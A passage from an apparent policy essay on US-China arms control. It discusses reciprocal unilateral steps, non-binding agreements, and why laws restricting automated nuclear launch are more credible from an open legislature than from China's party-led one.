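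In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a middle course in which a state announces a limited step, takes it alone, invites the other side to respond, and takes a further step if it does. Under this approach, the United States could pass both rules without conditions and offer to let Chinese officers observe a launch exercise if China invited American officers to one of its own. Inspections of launch equipment should come last and only on equal terms, because they could expose weaknesses.

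The response could be a non-binding agreement, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) says can still build trust. Participants in a meeting described in the bulletin expected no early arms control agreement between the United States and China but agreed that there were opportunities to reduce risks.

### Open and closed legislatures

Tying hands works only if someone can hold a leader accountable for breaking a promise. In the United States, that could be a congressional committee, an opposition party, a newspaper or an engineer who reports a violation. A foreign government can watch these people argue, and a law that has survived hostile questioning is better evidence of restraint than one that passed without debate.

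Openness also lets a rival see when the restraint is failing. Chinese analysts can read that the Trump administration has denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power through parts of the FY2026 defense act. They can also read Lowther and McGiffin's call for an American dead hand and may overestimate how much official support it has. An open country produces so much of this material that a suspicious reader can easily find something alarming in it.

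A rival would learn less from a Chinese statute with the same wording, because the legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party's leaders. Xi's stated policy may restrain officials nearly as well as a law would, because those who automated a launch against it would risk their careers. But it would not restrain Xi himself.

China has one practical advantage as a partner in talks. Its Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times, while in Washington several agencies share the work. One office with a clear mandate could therefore explain China's policy, though it may know little about how the military's launch systems work.

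If both countries passed matching laws, China would therefore learn more from the American statute than the United States would from the Chinese one. American negotiators would do better to ask Beijing for evidence whose credibility does not depend on an independent legislature, such as a detailed account of how an order reaches the missile forces, an invitation to watch an exercise or a physical barrier that inspectors could examine.
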